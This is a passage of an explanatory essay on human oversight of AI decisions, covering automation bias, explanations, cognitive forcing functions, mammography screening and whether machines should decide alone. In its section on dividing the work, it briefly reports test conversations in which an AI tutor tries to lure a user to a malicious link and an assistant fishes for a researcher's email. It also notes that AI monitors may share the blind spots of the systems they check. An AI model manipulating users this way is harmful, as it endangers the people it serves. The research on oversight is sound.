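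Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply it from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. For AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Awareness alone is a weak protection. In the flight experiments, reminders to verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate or review time per case, though its general requirement for effective oversight might rule out one-second reviews.

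The phrase "human in the loop" can also describe very different jobs. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) compare a driver who can only accept or reject the route a computer proposes, one who chooses from several routes, and one who plans the route together with the computer. They argue that the law pays too little attention to such differences. The third driver has the most influence and can see more of how the computer reached its answer, but it is harder to tell whether the driver or the computer caused a mistake.

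Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. Such policies can make matters worse by letting governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms on the assurance that a person will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame that person, as Elish would predict.

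One reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several, including giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it and treating the people it affects with dignity. Suppose a benefits office makes the right decision 95% of the time with a machine alone and 94% of the time with a human reviewer. A claimant might still prefer the reviewer for reasons these figures don't measure, because the reviewer can consider a letter the machine never saw, explain a refusal and answer for it on appeal.

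The reply holds only if people can use the review in practice to challenge a decision. Misra had lawyers, an expert witness and a jury, but it took her more than ten years to clear her name because she couldn't get the evidence she needed. A reviewer with two minutes per case and no authority to change the result would help a claimant even less.

Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. Agencies could test for more than accuracy. For example, they could give reviewers cases in which the machine is known to be wrong, then measure how often the people affected can get the evidence against them, how long appeals take and how often appeals correct the mistake.

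## What makes a pairing less likely to fail?

Almost anything that makes people more suspicious of a machine will help them catch some of its errors. It will usually also make them reject some of its correct answers, so we have to judge a remedy by both rates. If it raises the catch rate by *C* points and lowers the keep rate by *K* points, the pair becomes more accurate only when:

**(1 − *a*) × *C* > *a* × *K***

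When a machine is right 90% of the time, losing one point from the keep rate cancels out a nine-point gain in the catch rate. A warning that helps in an experiment where the machine is wrong half the time could therefore do harm in an office where it is wrong one time in ten.

### Explanations that people can check

An explanation might raise the catch rate without lowering the keep rate, because a reader can spot a bad argument and still accept a good one. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. They received recommendations and confidence scores from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some also saw explanations, such as highlighted words that had influenced the AI.

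On all three tasks, people and the AI did better together than either did alone. With beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scores reached 89%, and those who also saw explanations reached 88%. The explanations tended to make people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With book reviews, though, explanations of the AI's preferred answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes there.

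Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations fail when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. In their experiments, an AI suggested which exit a maze led to and highlighted a route as its explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In a small maze, the highlighted route didn't change how often people accepted a wrong exit, since they could easily find the way themselves. In a large maze, it led people to accept fewer wrong exits and raised their overall accuracy. The benefit depended on how easy the route was to check. When the researchers wrote the route out as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), people accepted about as many wrong exits as they did with no explanation.

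The mazes were unusually well suited to explanations because every wrong route had a visible fault and no right route did. But a model's argument for a wrong legal answer may have no fault a reader can see on the page.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or press a button to see them.

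The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient. The keep rates are rough estimates from the other two columns.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation straight away | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| With a forcing function | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people caught, but they still caught far fewer than they would have avoided working alone. Overall accuracy barely changed because people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct suggestions. On these figures, forcing would lower accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time.

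The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Waiting thirty seconds on each of 200 cases takes 100 minutes, almost a quarter of a seven-hour day. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to catch fewer of the AI's errors. So a company that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer may pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

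Studies with language models have given mixed results. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. People without AI solved 33% of them. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start solved 49%, and those who had the chance to answer alone first solved 67%. The last group also sent ChatGPT about twice as many prompts, so answering first seems to have made people more interested in its advice. The experiment shows that deciding first can raise the keep rate, but it couldn't measure the catch rate because ChatGPT's answers were always right.

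The order made less difference to doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, a customised GPT system compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first and 75% with their usual resources. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. The order may have mattered less because the written comparison made every clinician consider both opinions.

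Other attempts to use forcing functions have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a step, and some did both. None of these exercises significantly reduced the share of faulty drafts people accepted, compared with no exercise. According to the abstract, the questions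 about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but they significantly outperformed only the what-if questions. People rated the combination most helpful, although it had no clear benefit.

### Dividing the work

A person and a model can split a task instead of having the person review the whole answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They focused on questions where the model had low confidence, because human help should be most valuable there.

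In one arrangement, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model broke the question into subtasks, gave a person the ones it was unsure about, and then assembled a final answer. The table shows how often the final answers were right.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
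| Shown the model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Given subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers added 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as overreliance, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Judging by their confidence intervals, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if the display helped equally in both cases. The catch rate also didn't fall, although it had in the safety study by Shi and colleagues.

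Delegating subtasks avoided the asymmetry only because it produced no significant gain in either column. It seemed to help with questions made up of separate facts that someone could look up. On one set of about 20 such questions, delegation scored 55%, people alone 45%, and the model 30%.

It failed completely on questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided the problem into ten subtasks about gardening, the subject of the lesson. None covered the tutor's behaviour, so the people who helped had no chance to catch an error there.

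A pairing might fail less often if each kind of case went to whoever handles it best. In the conversations with hidden agendas, people working alone caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as an assistant fishing for a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats that people missed. Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the answers, so someone would need to test it on new cases.

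### A success in breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the new system detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

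*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's screening has found nothing and before her next one is due. Apart from tumours that grew after the scan, these are cancers that the whole system missed, so they are a rough measure of joint errors. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

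The trial was designed to show that the new system wasn't appreciably worse, and it did. But AusDoc's headline that AI cuts these cancers by 12% is too strong, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The difference in detection may slightly overstate the AI's benefit. The 80.5% is screening's share of all cancers found either at screening or between screenings, so it would also rise if the AI mainly helped to find slow-growing tumours that would not have caused symptoms for years. Even so, screening with AI performed at least as well as screening without it, with much less work from radiologists.

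This result is compatible with the low catch rate in the British mammography study, since cancers that the AI misses are much rarer in ordinary screening. The Swedish comparison doesn't show how often a lone radiologist found a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk. It also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks. The AI determined how many people looked at a scan, but at least one always did, which is an attractive feature.

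### Telling people when to doubt

Showing people when the machine is uncertain should direct their attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did not do significantly better than people who saw only its explanation. The wording of the uncertainty can have more effect. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person. This helps only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong.

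Accurate confidence scores may be less useful than exaggerated ones. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments in which people answered a question, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers sometimes overstated the AI's confidence, for example by showing 80% instead of 70%. This raised people's accuracy by 2% to 6%, depending on the task.

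People tended to ignore advice shown with a confidence of 60% or 70%, although the AI was usually a better judge than they were. Exaggerating that confidence made them follow the advice more often, which improved their decisions because most of the extra advice they accepted was right. Exaggeration would do harm with a weaker AI, and it might stop working once people found out about it.

Sometimes there is no useful estimate of uncertainty to display. For the questions about suspicious AI assistants, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence. None distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance.

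Warnings and training have had modest results. In the flight experiments, reminders to verify made no significant difference, and training reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that prompts at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases in advance. Part of the problem is probably too little effort rather than too little knowledge, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that payments for accuracy raised scores among people with AI advice but not among people without it.

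### Why a second AI may miss the same errors

Having a second model check the first costs much less than having a second person do it, but the check catches fewer mistakes when the models make the same errors. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, they share only about ten, and comparing their answers will expose about 90 of the first model's mistakes. If they share 50 errors and give the same wrong answer each time, the comparison will expose only 50, and the other 50 will reach the person as answers on which both models agree.

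The second model is 90% accurate in both situations, so a buyer can't judge how good a check it is from its accuracy alone. The buyer needs to know how often the second model is right on the cases the first model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share the blind spots of the systems they monitor, and the correlated errors that Elliot Kim and colleagues found support this warning.

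Comparing the models also produces false alarms. When the models share 50 errors, they disagree on 100 cases, and the first model is right in half of them. A person who always sided with the second model would correct 50 errors and introduce 50 new ones.

A check that uses different evidence should do better, such as a program that looks up every legal citation or a test that runs the code. These checks cover only part of an answer, though. Looking up a citation can confirm that the case exists, but not that it is relevant to the argument.

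### Supplying what the person lacks

Developers usually train an AI to be as accurate as possible by itself. James Zou, senior author of the study on exaggerated confidence, told Stanford HAI that they should instead train it to improve people's final performance. The AI that is most accurate by itself may not be the one that helps people perform best.

An AI that finds fewer cancers overall can be the better partner if it finds more of the cancers that the radiologist misses. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers. One AI finds 85, including 8 of the 20 she misses. Another finds 60, including 15 of those 20. If she keeps all her own findings and accepts every correct mark from the AI, she will detect 88 cancers with the first AI and 95 with the second.

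The second AI is also more dangerous if the radiologist stops searching for herself. If she looked only at the marked areas, she would find at most 85 cancers with the first AI and 60 with the second. A hospital that bought the second AI would need to make sure its radiologists still read the whole image, perhaps by showing them the marks only after they had finished.

Designers can also withhold advice that is likely to be weak. This might have improved the results of the chest X-ray experiment, in which the AI's uncertain predictions did harm. The display would have to distinguish "no advice" from "nothing found", or radiologists could mistake a blank screen for an all-clear.

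Bansal and colleagues tried a milder approach, in which the AI showed the case for two answers instead of one when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had intended. But they were not significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because someone can have good reason to doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

### Should the machine decide alone?

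If people overturn more of a machine's correct answers than they fix wrong ones, the machine would be more accurate alone. Bansal and colleagues listed eight earlier studies of AI explanations, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and house prices, and the AI alone did better than the human-AI team in all eight.

The argument also applies to expert work when models are stronger. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI alone scored 90%, compared with 82% to 85% for clinicians working with it, although the difference was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues also tested rules that used the model's answer unless confidence scores suggested that people would do better. Their best rule scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the rules couldn't reliably identify those questions.

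One objection to removing the person is that average accuracy can understate the value of preventing a rare disaster. Another is that tests may overstate the machine's performance by giving it a complete description of the case.

The machine may also get worse without anyone noticing. An organisation could reduce this risk by having people judge a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answers. If the machine is right about 90% of the time, 400 cases would be enough to estimate its accuracy to within about three percentage points. But this works only if the organisation can find out the right answers. People who judge only occasional samples may also lose the skill to judge them well.

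People may also override the machine badly because their employer gives them too little time or never tells them how their cases turned out. Automating the decision would then make permanent a problem the employer could have fixed. Joint activity testing could help show whether a better arrangement exists. The law may still require human oversight, whatever the tests show.

These objections support keeping a reviewer who has the time, information and authority to change a decision. They are a much weaker reason to keep one who approves nearly everything, since that person won't prevent many disasters or notice a decline, and may take the blame for both. The case for automation is strongest where decisions are frequent, mistakes are easy to reverse and the right answer is soon known.

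### A worked choice

Suppose a company's staff use a language model to answer factual questions but make the final decision themselves. The company can show each answer with only links to sources, or with links and a written explanation.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and responses from a supposed AI called Theta that was right half the time. The table shows their results and the formula's predictions for a model that is right 90% of the time.

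| What people saw | Keep rate | Catch rate | Pair, model at 50% | Pair, model at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Sources and explanation | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources raised both rates compared with the answer alone, even though people clicked on a link only about 28% of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources raised the keep rate by 6.5 points and lowered the catch rate by 8.7. The two displays are therefore equally good when:

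**6.5*a* = 8.7(1 − *a*), so *a* = 8.7/15.2 ≈ 0.57**

If the model is right more than about 57% of the time, the company will get more correct decisions by including the explanation. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the advantage is five percentage points. People took only three or four seconds longer per question with the explanation, so time hardly affects the choice.

The kind of mistake might. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does *w* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With the 90% model, leaving out the explanation does less harm when:

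**0.1 × 8.7 × *w* > 0.9 × 6.5, so *w* > 6.7**

A company would include the explanation when checking its suppliers' opening hours, but should probably show only the sources when checking whether two chemicals are safe to store together.

Both would need to measure their own staff's rates first. The people in the experiment received no feedback, and the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Staff who used a 90% model every day might learn to accept more of its answers, which would raise the keep rate and probably lower the catch rate.

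The company should also ask whether its staff need to make the decision. Even with the better display, the formula puts their accuracy at 74.2%, almost 16 points lower than the model's would be alone. With these rates, the pair would beat the model only if the model were right less than about 53% of the time.
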